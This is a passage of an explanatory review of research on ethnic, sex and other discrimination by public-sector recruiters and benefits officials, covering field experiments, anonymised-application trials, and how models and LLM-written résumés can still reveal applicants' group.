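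Interviews increase discrimination, which was not obvious in advance. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers*, an earlier draft by Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018), gives two reasons to expect interviews to reduce it. The most prejudiced employers have already rejected minority applicants on paper, so those applicants who reach an interview should meet fairer employers. Interviews also tell employers about the individual, so they should rely less on guesses based on the group. On the other hand, a face reveals ethnicity more clearly than a name does, and meeting someone may bring stereotypes to mind more strongly. The person who makes the final choice may also not be the one who drew up the shortlist, as in US federal hiring.

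These studies have the drawbacks of sending actors in person and describe employers in general, but they still weaken the case for treating equal callbacks as proof of fair hiring. Quillian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.21) between the discrimination in a study before the interview and the additional discrimination after it.

Cahuc's team built a mathematical model of how equal callbacks could lead to unequal hiring. It works like this:

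1. A recruiter believes that French applicants are, on average, slightly more productive than North African ones. Each interview costs time, so she invites the French applicants first.
2. Every further interview adds less to her chance of finding somebody good. She goes on to the North African applicants only if filling the post is worth the extra cost.
3. Filling a post is worth more to a public recruiter, because the wage comes from a budget that she can't spend on anything else. She may therefore invite everybody, and the callback gap disappears.
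4. She can still hire only one person. The interview shows part of what each candidate can do, and for the rest she relies on what she believes about the group. The gap comes back.

The higher value of filling a post has two opposing effects at the last step. More candidates compete for the job, which reduces the French candidates' advantage. But the recruiter will accept a weaker candidate rather than leave the post empty, which helps French candidates more than others. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

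For a job with 13 applicants, the team assumed that public employers interview everyone, while private employers interview all the French applicants and half of the North African ones. It estimated productivity from French wage data. In the model, a French interviewee in the public sector has a 9.2 percent chance of being hired, and a North African interviewee has a 6.9 percent chance. In the private sector, the chances are 10.0 and 7.8 percent. A North African interviewee's chance is therefore about 75 percent of a French interviewee's in the public sector, slightly lower than the 78 percent in the private sector.

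Cahuc's team emphasises that result, but the comparison between sectors changes when it starts from the application. Since only half of the North African applicants get a private interview, their chance of a private job is 3.9 percent, against 10.0 percent for French applicants. In the public sector, the chances are 6.9 and 9.2 percent. So even if the model is right, a North African applicant faces much less discrimination overall from public employers.

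There are also reasons to doubt the model. It explains equal callbacks by assuming that public employers interview everyone, but in the experiment they ignored about 95 percent of applications. And if employers underpay North African workers, wage data will make those workers look less productive than they are. The team observed no interviews, but it cites studies showing that people of North African origin are as underrepresented among new public employees in France as among new private ones. Bias after the interview would produce that pattern, but so would fewer applications or differences in qualifications.

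### Does formal procedure hold bias back?

If public recruiters hold much the same views as private ones but act on them less, their procedures are an obvious explanation. In Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments, discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to their criteria in advance. Having to justify a score to colleagues may also make recruiters more careful. BRISPO attributes the lack of an ethnic gap to the Flemish government's standardised process, but the researchers sent no matching applications to employers without such a process. Under the same process, male recruiters still invited far more men than women.

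In *Same Different but not Same Same*, Auer, Ekemen and colleagues (2022) sent German municipalities unsolicited enquiries about internships, which the rules on public appointments do not cover. Applicants with Turkish and Italian names were consistently at a disadvantage compared with those with German names, in both periods tested. Auer and colleagues conclude that discrimination becomes more likely where public institutions fill positions without regulation. The results fit that conclusion and count against the idea that officials have absorbed the principle of equal treatment and apply it without being told to. But unsolicited enquiries differ from applications for advertised jobs in more than legal status, since an office can ignore an enquiry simply because nobody has the task of answering it.

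Local authorities in France have more freedom in hiring than central government does, so if rules restrain bias, the French experiment should find more of it in local authorities. Their callback rate was about 1.1 percentage points lower for North African applicants, roughly half the gap among private employers, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Cahuc's team takes this as evidence that strict rules do not explain the equal treatment in the public sector, though the sample could just as well have been too small to detect a difference.

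In *Organizational Context of Ethnic Discrimination*, Buttler, Bjørnshagen and colleagues (2025) measured procedures more directly. They asked 1,752 people with recruiting experience in Germany, Norway, Poland and Romania how likely their own organisation was to hire each of six hypothetical applicants. The recruiters rated Ukrainians about 14 percent lower than comparable natives, and a second group (Syrian, Belarusian or Nepalese, depending on the country) more than 17 percent lower. Public employers penalised this second group about 4 points less than private employers did, but much of that difference disappeared when the team controlled for diversity policies and other features of the organisations.

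Documented recruitment, clear criteria and little freedom to bypass them made no measurable difference to the penalty foreigners faced. But where one person handled the recruitment alone, the penalty was about 10 points larger for Ukrainians and 7 or 8 points larger for the other group.

These were ratings of imaginary people, and Buttler and colleagues did not assign the procedures at random, so organisations that use panels may differ in other ways too. They also relied on recruiters' descriptions of their own workplaces. Many recruiters said their organisation had formal criteria that managers could bypass, which may be why the criteria seemed to have so little effect. By contrast, in an earlier Norwegian study that Buttler and colleagues cite, Arnfinn Midtbøen interviewed employers who had unknowingly taken part in a field experiment and found less ethnic discrimination where hiring was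 more formal.

It is therefore reasonable to think that formal hiring procedures reduce discrimination, but this is unproven. The evidence for involving more than one person is somewhat better. Rules that a manager can set aside probably do little to restrain bias. In a convincing test, a public employer would fill similar posts, use binding criteria for a randomly chosen share of them, and track candidates through to the job offer.

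### Age and looks

There is little evidence about discrimination by age or looks in public hiring. The French applicants were all 20, and Buttler's hypothetical applicants were all 22 or 25. The Flemish experiment varied origin, sex and health, and the German one covered origin and sex. None of the four studies tested looks.

The gap in evidence on age and looks in public hiring is serious because both appear to matter at least as much as ethnicity in hiring generally. Correspondence experiments could fill part of the gap for age, which employers can usually work out from the dates on a CV. Looks are harder to study because employers don't see applicants until the interview unless they attach a photograph.

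Results for ethnicity cannot substitute for the missing results either. The Flemish recruiters showed no clear bias by origin, but the men among them showed a large bias by sex. Public employers who treat minority applicants fairly may still reject older or less attractive applicants as often as other employers do.

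## How much discrimination is there in benefits decisions made by officials?

Officials who decide benefit claims treat some groups worse than others in similar circumstances, but the evidence is thinner than for hiring, and in some programmes officials treat those groups better. Researchers can't test a disability office with fictitious claims, so they analyse real decisions, ask officials to judge hypothetical clients, or send offices simple enquiries. Few agencies measure the bias of their own staff, though Amsterdam measured its welfare investigators' bias as a baseline for judging an algorithm. So there is no overall figure comparable to the pooled callback ratios for employers, but there is a fair amount of evidence about where bias tends to appear.

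### Incapacity benefits in Israel

The most direct evidence comes from *Discrimination of Minority Welfare Claimants in the Real World* (Assouline, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2022). The paper compares doctors' actual judgments on incapacity benefit claims by Muslims and Jews in an Israeli government programme between 2015 and 2017.

Approval rates alone would have been weak evidence of discrimination, because one group's claimants may have been sicker than the other's. The team therefore kept only claimants who had passed a strict threshold of medical disability, so that nobody disputed their medical condition. The doctors still had to judge whether these claimants should receive full, partial or no compensation.

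Although their organisation was committed to equality, Jewish doctors were more likely to reject Muslim claimants than Jewish ones, and more likely to recommend partial compensation for Jewish claimants. Recommendations for full compensation did not differ between the two groups.

As an invented example, suppose 100 Jews and 100 Muslims pass the threshold. The doctors award full compensation to 40 of each, award partial compensation to 35 Jews and 25 Muslims, and reject 25 Jews and 35 Muslims. Every claimant gets one of these three results, so when the full awards are equal, the gap in partial awards must equal the gap in rejections. Both gaps therefore reflect the same finding, that Muslims were more likely than Jews to be rejected instead of getting partial compensation.

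### Was it implicit prejudice?

Assouline and colleagues then asked why the doctors discriminated. *Interventions to reduce bureaucratic discrimination* (Thomann, James and Deruelle, 2024) summarises the main possible explanations. Officials may dislike a group, or they may guess about individuals from group averages, and both are usually conscious. Aversive racism, psychologists' term for prejudice in people who reject prejudice, is unconscious. It appears when ambiguity or mental load stops an official from working through the evidence systematically.

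These explanations should produce different patterns in the records. Doctors who simply disliked Muslims would likely give them less at every level, including full compensation. A bias that depends on ambiguity should appear when the evidence is mixed but not when it is overwhelming. Assouline and colleagues concluded that the best explanation for the doctors' decisions was implicit prejudice triggered by complex and ambiguous cases.

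The pattern fits that explanation, but it fits others too. A doctor who consciously assumes that Muslim claimants exaggerate more would also rely on the assumption mainly when the file leaves room for doubt. A doctor who dislikes Muslims and wants to hide it would discriminate in borderline cases, because rejecting somebody who obviously can't work would be hard to defend. It is also unclear why ambiguity should matter at only one of the two lines. Choosing between partial and full compensation takes judgement too, yet Muslims did not lose out there.

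Everyone in the comparison was ill enough to pass the medical threshold, but they may still differ in how ill they are and in their education and work history. If such differences legitimately affect what a person can still do, they could explain part of the gap. But if doctors were also harsher on Muslims at the threshold, the Muslims who passed it would be sicker on average than the Jews who did, and the study would understate the discrimination.

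Altogether, this is good evidence that doctors treated Muslims worse and weaker evidence that they did so without noticing.

The premise that incapacity is hard to judge has firmer support. HealthDay's *Doctors' Opinions Vary Widely on Approval of Disability Benefits* (2017) describes a review of 23 studies from 12 countries, led by Regina Kunz of the University of Basel. In 63 percent of the studies, medical experts showed only low to moderate agreement about whether claimants could work. They agreed more when they used a standardised method of assessment. Disagreement is not bias in itself, but biased conclusions are hard to spot if two competent doctors can reach opposite conclusions about the same file.

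### Discretion in a rule-bound scheme

Disability insurance assessments in the Netherlands are highly standardised, and software does part of the assessment. *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* (Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues, 2023) examined the applications made between January 2006 and July 2017, excluding the roughly 30 percent that the agency decided without assessing the person's capacity to work.

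The scheme insures people against lost earnings, so it defines disability as a percentage:

degree of disability = (1 − earnings the person is still capable of ÷ earnings before the disability) × 100

Below 35 percent, an applicant gets nothing. Benefits then rise in steps at 45, 55, 65 and 80 percent. An assessor reaches the figure as follows:

1. A doctor records what the applicant can and can't do, using a standard form.
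2. The assessor enters this into an algorithm together with the applicant's education and basic skills, and the algorithm lists jobs that the applicant could do.
3. The algorithm can't take account of mental capacity or social skills, so the assessor goes through the list, starting with the jobs that imply the least disability, and picks the first three that are feasible.
4. The median wage of those three jobs, and the shortest hours among them, give the earnings the person is still capable of.
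5. The assessor can rule out a job, replace it with one further down the list, and see what happens to the benefit.

Two hypothetical applicants can each still earn €600 a week. The first used to earn €1,200, so is 50 percent disabled and gets €420 a week in benefits. The second used to earn €720, so is 17 percent disabled and gets nothing. If the assessor decides that the better-paid jobs on the second applicant's list are too stressful, and the remaining ones pay €460, the applicant's degree of disability rises to 36 percent and the benefit to about €200 a week.

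Assessors rule out jobs selectively, in favor of low-wage applicants. Earnings before disability drop suddenly just above the thresholds, as one would expect if assessors were lifting low-wage applicants over them. The records also show directly that, among applicants who ended up just above a threshold, those with low wages were more likely to have got there because an assessor had ruled out jobs. A rejected applicant from the top third of wages would have had an estimated 13 percent chance of an award from another assessor chosen at random. The chance was close to zero for one from the bottom third, apparently because assessors had already lifted those they could over the thresholds. About a quarter of assessors were more lenient than average with one wage group and stricter than average with another.

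Many people would sympathise with these assessors, since the formula can refuse a badly disabled cleaner and pay a less disabled manager. Garcia-Gomez and colleagues suggest that some assessors may favour poorer applicants without consciously comparing them with others. Still, the scheme was one of the most rule-based in the world, and assessors' sympathies affected who got paid at the one step where assessors could overrule the software. Their sympathies helped poorer people, but an assessor could also use that step against a group.

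### Sanctions in Florida

After the US welfare reform of 1996, case managers gained the power to cut or stop payments to clients who broke programme rules. *Deciding to Discipline* (Schram, Soss and colleagues, 2009) tested whether race affects these sanctions in Florida. Case managers read descriptions of fictional clients who had broken a rule. The descriptions differed only in the client's race or ethnicity and in whether they included something discrediting, such as an earlier sanction. State guidelines required decisions to rest on the client's current behaviour, so neither should have counted.

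A study of benefits sanctions, summarised by one of its researchers on the sociology website The Society Pages, found that case managers treated Black and white clients the same when the client had no earlier sanction. An earlier sanction made them more likely to sanction a Black client but had no effect for a white client. Among clients with an earlier sanction, Black clients were 29 percent more likely than white clients to receive a new one. Two thirds of the case managers were women of colour, and the case managers' own race made no difference to the result.

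Hidden differences between real clients can't explain this, because the researchers varied the descriptions themselves. Hostility to an outside group is also unlikely, since so many of the officials belonged to minorities. A shared stereotype is a more likely explanation. If case managers associate Black clients with unwillingness to work, a Black client's earlier sanction may seem to confirm it, while a white client's looks like a lapse. Schram and colleagues regard this as implicit racial bias. But a case manager could also consciously believe that a past sanction is a worse sign in a Black client, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish between the two.

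Decisions about hypothetical cases have no consequences, so the team also analysed Florida's records of real sanctions. As in the experiment, an earlier sanction raised the chance of a new one significantly more for Black clients than for white clients. The results for Latina clients were mixed. The Society Pages gives sanction rates of 28 percent for Black clients and 14 percent for white clients, but attributes them to clients with no earlier sanction. That doesn't fit the article's own account, so the size of the real-world gap is uncertain.

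Racial disparities in American welfare also come from differences between states' rules. By 2001, more than three fifths of families in the most restrictive state programmes were Black, while more than three fifths of those in the least restrictive were white. Case managers could not have removed this disparity by applying their local rules evenly.

### Opposite results in Denmark

In 2018, Mogens Jin Pedersen, Justin Stritch and Frederik Thuesen found in an experiment that caseworkers in Danish employment agencies were more likely to recommend sanctions for ethnic minority clients than for ethnic Danes. Another Danish experiment used the same approach and reached the opposite conclusion. In the 2018 study, the bias was weaker among more experienced caseworkers. Experience may teach people to judge a case on its facts, but because the researchers could not assign it at random, it is also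 possible that those who stay in the job for many years were less biased from the start.

Petersen (2021), a different researcher with a similar name, found that caseworkers with highly vulnerable clients were less likely to sanction those of non-Western origin than ethnic Danes. Petersen had expected the opposite, in line with the finding above. Interviews suggested that caseworkers perceived the two groups' problems differently, according to *Disciplining the Danes?*, an earlier version of the study. A caseworker might, for instance, attribute a refugee's missed appointment to trauma or poor Danish, and an ethnic Dane's to a lack of effort.

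Both groups of caseworkers used ethnicity, but they inferred different things from it. Discretion lets caseworkers act on a stereotype, and whether this hurts or helps a client depends on what the stereotype leads them to believe about that kind of client in that programme. An estimate of discrimination in one benefit therefore can't safely be applied to another, even within one small country.

### Getting an answer, and getting a useful one

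People have to find out how to claim a benefit before they can apply. Researchers can study discrimination at this stage with something close to a correspondence experiment, because they can send an enquiry without a medical file.

In an experiment published in 2017, Katherine Levine Einstein and David Glick emailed US public housing officials to ask for help with applying, using names that suggested the sender was white, Black or Hispanic. Officials replied to Black and white senders at equal rates, and there was only limited evidence that they replied less often to Hispanic senders. In their replies, however, officials were 20 percentage points less likely to greet Hispanic senders by name.

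In the same year, Johannes Hemker and Anselm Rink studied the quality of officials' answers, which is more consequential than a missing greeting. They wrote to all of Germany's welfare offices with questions whose answers could be graded, and varied the sender's apparent origin along with four other traits. Reply rates were statistically indistinguishable, but people who appeared not to be German received significantly worse answers, which could discourage them from applying.

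Counting only replies would have shown no discrimination in these offices. Measuring only the quality of replies can also mislead. Suppose an office gets 100 letters from each group. It answers 80 from the majority, 60 of them usefully, and 60 from the minority, 45 of them usefully. Three quarters of the replies are useful in both groups, but 60 majority senders got a useful reply and only 45 minority senders did. Dividing useful replies by letters sent accounts for differences in both how often offices reply and how useful their replies are.

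Hemker and Rink also found signs that discrimination was greater in offices run by local governments than in those that belong to the national bureaucracy. They did not assign offices to either type, so the cause could be looser supervision or other differences between places that run their own offices and places that don't.

### Attitudes to claimants in general

Officials may also think badly of benefit claimants in general. *An evaluation of the nature and effects of negative implicit attitudes*, a small British study by de Vries, looked for such attitudes using a test related to the Implicit Association Test that needs no comparison group. Each word appeared for 650 milliseconds. In one round, participants had to press the space bar for words about benefit claimants and for negative words such as "useless". In another, they had to press it for claimant words and positive words.

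On average, participants found the first round easier, including those who reported no negative feelings about claimants. People with stronger negative associations were also more likely to think benefits were too high and the government should cut them, whatever their stated view of claimants. De Vries calls this an effect of implicit attitudes, but it is a correlation, and people's politics may equally have led them to form the associations.

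The study provides little evidence about officials, because its 112 participants came from a University of Oxford research pool, 40 percent of them were in full-time education, and they made no decisions about anybody's claim. Also, an official with a low opinion of claimants in general would be stingier with all of them, which is unfair but creates no gap between groups. A gap would arise only if that opinion combined with another stereotype, as seems to have happened in Florida.

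### When officials' bias grows

Ambiguity is the best-supported condition for bias. It is central to the Israeli study's explanation, and experts' disagreement about incapacity shows how common it is. Complexity probably works in a similar way, because an official who can't weigh everything in a thick file has to choose what to look at. But the Israeli team inferred the influence of both from real cases without varying either, so the ambiguous cases may have differed in some other way.

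Officials can discriminate only where they have a choice to make. The Dutch scheme suggests that detailed rules reduce this discretion and shift what remains, in that case to a single step. Rules against considering a factor are weaker than rules that remove the choice. Florida's guidelines excluded past sanctions, but case managers still took them into account, and only for Black clients.

One Danish experiment supports inexperience as a cause of discrimination, but the evidence on workload is mixed. The psychology of haste suggests that overloaded officials should discriminate more. In an experiment that Thomann and colleagues cite, Simon Calmar Andersen and Thorbjørn Sejr Guul found that Danish schoolteachers discriminated less when their workload was lighter. But PoliSciData's *High COVID Workloads Did Not Raise Bureaucratic Discrimination in Denmark* reports Karoline Larsen Kolstad's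 finding that the sudden extra work of the pandemic did not increase discrimination against minority clients of Danish public services. It would therefore be unwise to expect smaller caseloads alone to make benefits decisions fairer.

### Sex, age and looks

Most of this research concerns ethnicity, race or religion. The best evidence on sex comes from American disability insurance. Hamish Low and Luigi Pistaferri compared survey answers about people's health with official decisions, and found in 2019 that women with a severe and lasting disability were about 20 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar men. Officials seem to have wrongly judged that women could find other work more easily than men with the same conditions, qualifications and experience. They make that judgement in the last of the procedure's five steps, after the medical questions. Garcia-Gomez and colleagues,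 who cite the study, note that such evidence is rare.

Age discrimination is harder to study where the law lets officials consider age, as in American disability claims, because a researcher would have to show that officials gave age more weight than the law allows. None of the benefits studies described here tested whether claimants' looks affected decisions, even though doctors and caseworkers often meet claimants in person.

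### What reduces it

Thomann and colleagues searched more than 16,000 publications for studies of ways to reduce discrimination by officials who deal with the public, including welfare staff, police officers and teachers. They found 53. About half concerned race or ethnicity, and sex was the next most common subject. Only ten were field or survey experiments.

| Measure | Studies that found less discrimination |
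|---|---|
| Reaching out to clients, for instance in their own language | 9 of 9 |
| Training against bias | 9 of 10 |
| Hiring staff who resemble the population served | 15 of 22 |
| Inclusive policies and practices | 6 of 9 |
| Accountability, including limits on discretion | 2 of 3 |
| Lower caseloads | 1 of 1 |

The review calls the first three measures reliably effective, but it relies on an unjustified assumption. It treats a study of a useless measure as equally likely to find less discrimination, more, or no clear change, so such a measure should appear to work in only a third of studies. If journals prefer to publish successes, a useless measure could easily appear to work in nine studies out of ten. Counting studies also gives a weak study the same weight as a strong one and ignores the size of the effects.

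Most of the ten studies on training measured attitudes rather than decisions, and three were themselves reviews. Thomann and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of lasting changes in behaviour. The British government's advisers reached the same conclusion before the government withdrew unconscious bias training.

Only three studies dealt with accountability, though limits on discretion address the condition that recurs most often in the research on benefits. The review also cites a 2009 study by Jeffrey Wenger and Vicky Wilkins as evidence that reducing human involvement in a decision can reduce discrimination. They studied American states that switched from taking unemployment insurance claims in person to taking them by telephone, which gave local officials less say in whose claims went ahead. They found that women did better under the new system.

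## Does hiding who the applicant is remove the bias?

Blinding withholds the applicant's name, sex and other details that reveal group membership but, unlike limits on discretion, doesn't restrict the official's choices. Officials can't discriminate on something they can't detect, so blinding should remove bias at the stage where it applies, whichever group that bias favours. Trials in hiring support this fairly well. There is less evidence on benefits decisions, where an office could hide a claimant's name from staff who work from the file, but not from a doctor who examines the claimant.

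### Australian officials who favoured women

Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, tested blinding on more than 2,100 officials from 14 Australian government agencies. Each official read 16 CVs for an invented senior post and chose a shortlist of five. The researchers randomly divided the officials into three groups:

- One group saw eight CVs with women's names and eight with men's names.
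- Another saw the same CVs with the sexes swapped, so that Gary Richards became Wendy Richards.
- The rest saw the same CVs with numbers instead of names.

A woman's name made a CV 2.9 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than the same CV with a number instead of a name, and a man's name made it 3.2 percent less likely. These effects are small. With five places for 16 candidates, the average CV had a 31 percent chance, so a woman's name raised the chance to about 32 percent and a man's name lowered it to about 30 percent. With blinding, women would have lost roughly one place in every 14 shortlists.

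Officials also favoured minority candidates, by 5.8 percent for men and 8.6 percent for women. Among the individual minority candidates, only the Indigenous woman had a statistically significant advantage, of 22 percent. One agency was 55 percent more likely to shortlist minority men when it could identify them, while others showed no significant preference. Hiscox and colleagues therefore advise caution about blinding in general, but accept that it may suit some agencies.

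The officials knew they were in a study, and none of them would have to work with the person they chose. Leaving out the few who might have guessed that the study was about bias did not change the results, and a separate survey found that the participants' views on diversity were typical of staff at their level. Neither check shows how officials would choose for a real job. The public service had announced a gender equality strategy the year before, so officials could have given the answer their employer wanted without guessing the study's purpose. An earlier correspondence experiment found that Australian employers discriminated against ethnic minorities when hiring for entry-level jobs.

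### French firms that made allowances

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a much larger effect in the same direction, from a French trial with real vacancies. For each vacancy, the public employment service randomly chose whether to send the firm ordinary résumés or anonymous ones, which left out the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family details.

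In France, minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview with ordinary résumés and 13 points less likely with anonymous ones, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. According to *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a newspaper report in The Connexion, a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22 when résumés were anonymous, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six.

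Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. First, participation was voluntary, and 62 percent of the invited firms took part. With ordinary résumés, these firms were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that refused, so the trial tested blinding on the employers who needed it least. Second, removing names stopped the participating firms from giving less weight to interrupted careers and other bad signs when a candidate belonged to a minority. They had done this with ordinary résumés, perhaps because they knew how hard it was for minority candidates to find work.

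The trial is therefore good evidence that voluntary blinding can backfire, but it can't show what compulsory blinding would do in the firms that refused. France passed a law in 2006 requiring anonymous applications but never enforced it, and the government abandoned the policy in 2015.

### Three city governments

City governments have tried hiding applicants' identities when filling their own vacancies. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) compares two districts of Gothenburg that used anonymous forms with one that didn't. *Labor Market Discrimination of Minorities?* (Bøg and Kranendonk, 2011) studies the Dutch city of Nijmegen, where staff whited out names, birthplaces and nationalities on applications to some departments. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) studies a 2020 pilot in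 Helsinki that covered 13 job titles. In all three cities, managers learned who the applicants were after choosing whom to interview.

| City and group | Chance of interview, with names | Chance of interview, without names | Job offers or hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg: women compared with men | 6 points lower | No clear gap | Blinding raised women's relative chances by about 7 points |
| Gothenburg: non-Western compared with Swedish origin | 9 points lower | No clear gap | No clear effect of blinding |
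| Nijmegen: minority compared with majority names | 7 points lower | 1 point lower | No clear discrimination overall |
| Helsinki: foreign compared with Finnish names | 4 points lower | Gap closed | Gap closed |

None of these was a properly randomised trial. The Gothenburg districts volunteered, administrators in Nijmegen chose which departments would take part, and Helsinki gave up randomising early because it had too few vacancies. Even so, chance or local differences are unlikely to have closed the interview gap for ethnic minorities in all three places.

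In Nijmegen, the invitation rate for minority applicants was about 9 percent with or without names, while the rate for majority applicants was 16 percent with names and 10 percent without. The blinded departments had more applicants per vacancy and made fewer offers, so everyone's chances were probably lower there anyway. The gap between the two groups within each set of departments is therefore better evidence of blinding's effect than the change in either group's rate, which could suggest that blinding harmed majority applicants without helping minority applicants.

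Gothenburg and Helsinki had conflicting results after the interview stage. In Gothenburg, women kept their advantage at the job offer stage but applicants of non-Western origin did not. That would fit the evidence that employers discriminate again after meeting candidates, but the estimate is uncertain because there were only 167 job offers. In Helsinki, applicants with foreign names also gained at the hiring stage. That finding is weaker than it looks, because the city could confirm anonymising only 44 of the pilot's 99 vacancies, and its records of who was hired were less complete for those jobs. Recorded hires for those jobs also fell from 4.3 to 2.2 per 100 applicants, which would shrink a gap measured in percentage points even if managers discriminated as much as before.

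When Helsinki made blinding voluntary after the pilot, the managers who chose it were younger than the others, and more likely to be men and Finnish speakers. Kanninen and colleagues could not tell whether these managers discriminated more or less than the others, so an agency that leaves the choice to managers can't assume that the ones who discriminate will opt in.

### Which bias blinding removes

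Blinding removes bias for or against a group, but only if the bias depends on the hidden information and that information stays hidden. Minority applicants got more interviews under blinding in Gothenburg, because managers had been passing them over, but fewer in France, because firms had been judging them more leniently. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review from IZA World of Labor, concludes that blinding can reduce discrimination only where there is a lot of it. An agency should measure how its own staff treat named and unnamed applications before adopting blinding.

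Whether losing a favourable bias counts as harm depends on the aim. In the Australian study, blinding removed a small advantage for women. That is a success for someone who wants officials to judge each file without regard to sex, but a setback for someone who wants more women in senior posts. On ethnicity, the personnel department in Gothenburg's comparison district likewise saw anonymous applications as an obstacle to its work on diversity.

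### An anonymous essay that disadvantaged women

Blinding also assumes that the remaining information is a fair guide to merit. *Culture as a Hiring Criterion* (Meurs and Puhani, 2021) tests this assumption in the French civil service, which marks its written entrance examinations anonymously. It covers applicants for management posts in regional administration between 2007 and 2012. The examination score alone decided who got in. Successful candidates then spent a year in training, with internships and tests based on the work they would do.

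Women did better in training than men with the same examination scores, by 0.19 standard deviations. At that difference, an average woman would outscore roughly 57 of every 100 men with the same examination results. The difference was larger, at 0.24, among candidates from outside the civil service. If the examination measured what the job requires, men and women with the same scores should have done equally well in training.

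Outside candidates had to write an essay about "common culture", which covered topics such as the internet as a forum for public debate. Women scored 0.11 standard deviations lower on it than men who later did equally well in training. Candidates already working in the civil service instead solved an administrative problem using a file of documents, and women had no such disadvantage on that task. The essay may have favoured men because more of them had studied subjects like history and political science, while more women had studied law.

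Performance in training is only a proxy for performance in the job, and women may have worked harder during the year. Favouritism by supervisors is a less likely explanation, because women also did better on the anonymous written tests in training. Meurs and Puhani compare the essay to the requirement in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The employer required a high school diploma, which seemed unrelated to performance in some of the jobs. Black people in North Carolina were about half as likely as white people to have one. In both cases the remedy is to change the criterion, since hiding more about the applicant would make no difference.

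### How a model can find the group again

For a model trained on past cases, blinding means deleting the column that records the group. Amsterdam left gender and nationality out of the 15 features in its welfare model, and some game-based hiring tests use no demographic data. But training gives weight to any remaining feature that helps predict the label, including proxies, which reveal a person's group even when the data doesn't record it.

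Suppose an agency trains a model on 200 equally qualified past applicants, 100 from the majority and 100 from a minority. Officials invited 40 of the majority applicants and 20 of the minority ones. They ignored where people lived, but most majority applicants lived in the north of the city and most minority applicants in the south.

| | North: applicants | North: invited | South: applicants | South: invited |
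|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | 32 | 20 | 8 |
| Minority | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 100 | 24 |

The agency deletes the group column and keeps the district. The model gives northerners a score of 0.36 and southerners 0.24, the shares of each that officials invited. If the agency invites everyone who scores above 0.30, it invites 80 of the 100 majority applicants and 20 of the 100 minority ones. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points under the officials to 60 under the blinded model. The agency also rejects 20 majority applicants because they live in the south, which the officials never held against anyone.

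Deleting the district would fix this example, but real applications contain many weak clues to the applicant's group. Suppose two groups are equally large and each clue alone points to the right group 70 percent of the time. If the clues are independent within each group, a majority vote of three clues is right 78 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right 98 percent of the time. Some clues, such as language skills, may also matter for the job, so an agency that deletes every clue can lose information it needs.

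People can use proxies too. About 11 percent of Gothenburg's anonymous forms revealed where the applicant had studied, despite instructions to leave that out. Excluding applications with signs of such leaks did not change the results, perhaps because a manager reading 30 forms does not look for faint patterns across thousands of cases.

### Anonymous résumés that still reveal sex

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, measured how much an anonymised text can still reveal about the applicant. They took 30 real jobseekers' profiles that contained no personal details and had LLMs write a German résumé for each profile under 40 different names. The names were split evenly between male and female, and between German and Turkish. They then removed the names and personal details from the résumés and neutralised gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin* (a female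 consultant) became *Berater*.

Next they trained a simple model to guess the sex of the original name from the remaining words, and tested it on profiles it had not seen in training. Random guessing would be right half the time. The model was right 83 percent of the time for résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, 88 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.

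The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the LLMs used more often in résumés with women's names. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann*. The cleaning rule merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form, *Fachfrau*, but left *Fachkraft* separate, so the choice of term still revealed the applicant's sex. A better rule would merge all three, but someone has to find each such clue before a rule can remove it.

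The model barely distinguished Turkish from German names, with an accuracy of 50 to 52 percent for the same three LLMs. However, the German and Turkish résumés came from identical profiles, so only the LLM's reaction to a name could reveal ethnicity. A real applicant's résumé may also contain other clues, such as schools, languages and voluntary work.

The three LLMs were dated by late 2026, and résumés that people write themselves may contain different clues. Inferring someone's sex from a text is also not discrimination by itself, since a screening system might never use the clue. But Leininger and colleagues cite an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which subtle social and cultural markers in anonymised résumés led LLMs to produce unequal results.

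### Why a model may need to know the group

Removing applicants' group from the data can also make a model less accurate, for the same reason that blinding backfired in France. Suppose an agency uses fair ratings of past staff to predict who will do well in a job. Among applicants with a career gap, 50 percent of majority applicants would do well, compared with 70 percent of minority applicants, because more of the minority applicants' gaps came from employers turning them away.

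If three quarters of the applicants with gaps belong to the majority, a model without the group column gives every applicant with a gap the average score, 0.55. At a threshold of 0.60, it rejects them all, including 70 good candidates out of every 100 from the minority. With the group column, the model scores minority applicants with gaps at 0.70 and majority ones at 0.50, so it makes fewer mistakes and accepts more minority applicants.

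That only works if the label is fair. In the two-district example, the label was the officials' own biased choices, so a model that used the group column would score majority applicants at 0.40 and minority applicants at 0.20, exactly reproducing the officials' bias.

Even with such a label, the group column can help during training. In both districts, officials invited 40 percent of majority applicants and 20 percent of minority applicants, so a model that includes the group can learn that the district makes no difference. The agency can then score everyone as if they belonged to the same group, and all 200 equally qualified applicants get the same score. The method works less well if officials also judged the same qualification differently depending on the group, for instance by discounting minority applicants' experience.

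The main argument against using the group in the score itself is that it treats people differently because of their group. In the career-gap example, this is statistical discrimination against the majority, and half of the rejected majority applicants would have done well. The law may also forbid it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

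### Recording the group without showing it to the decider

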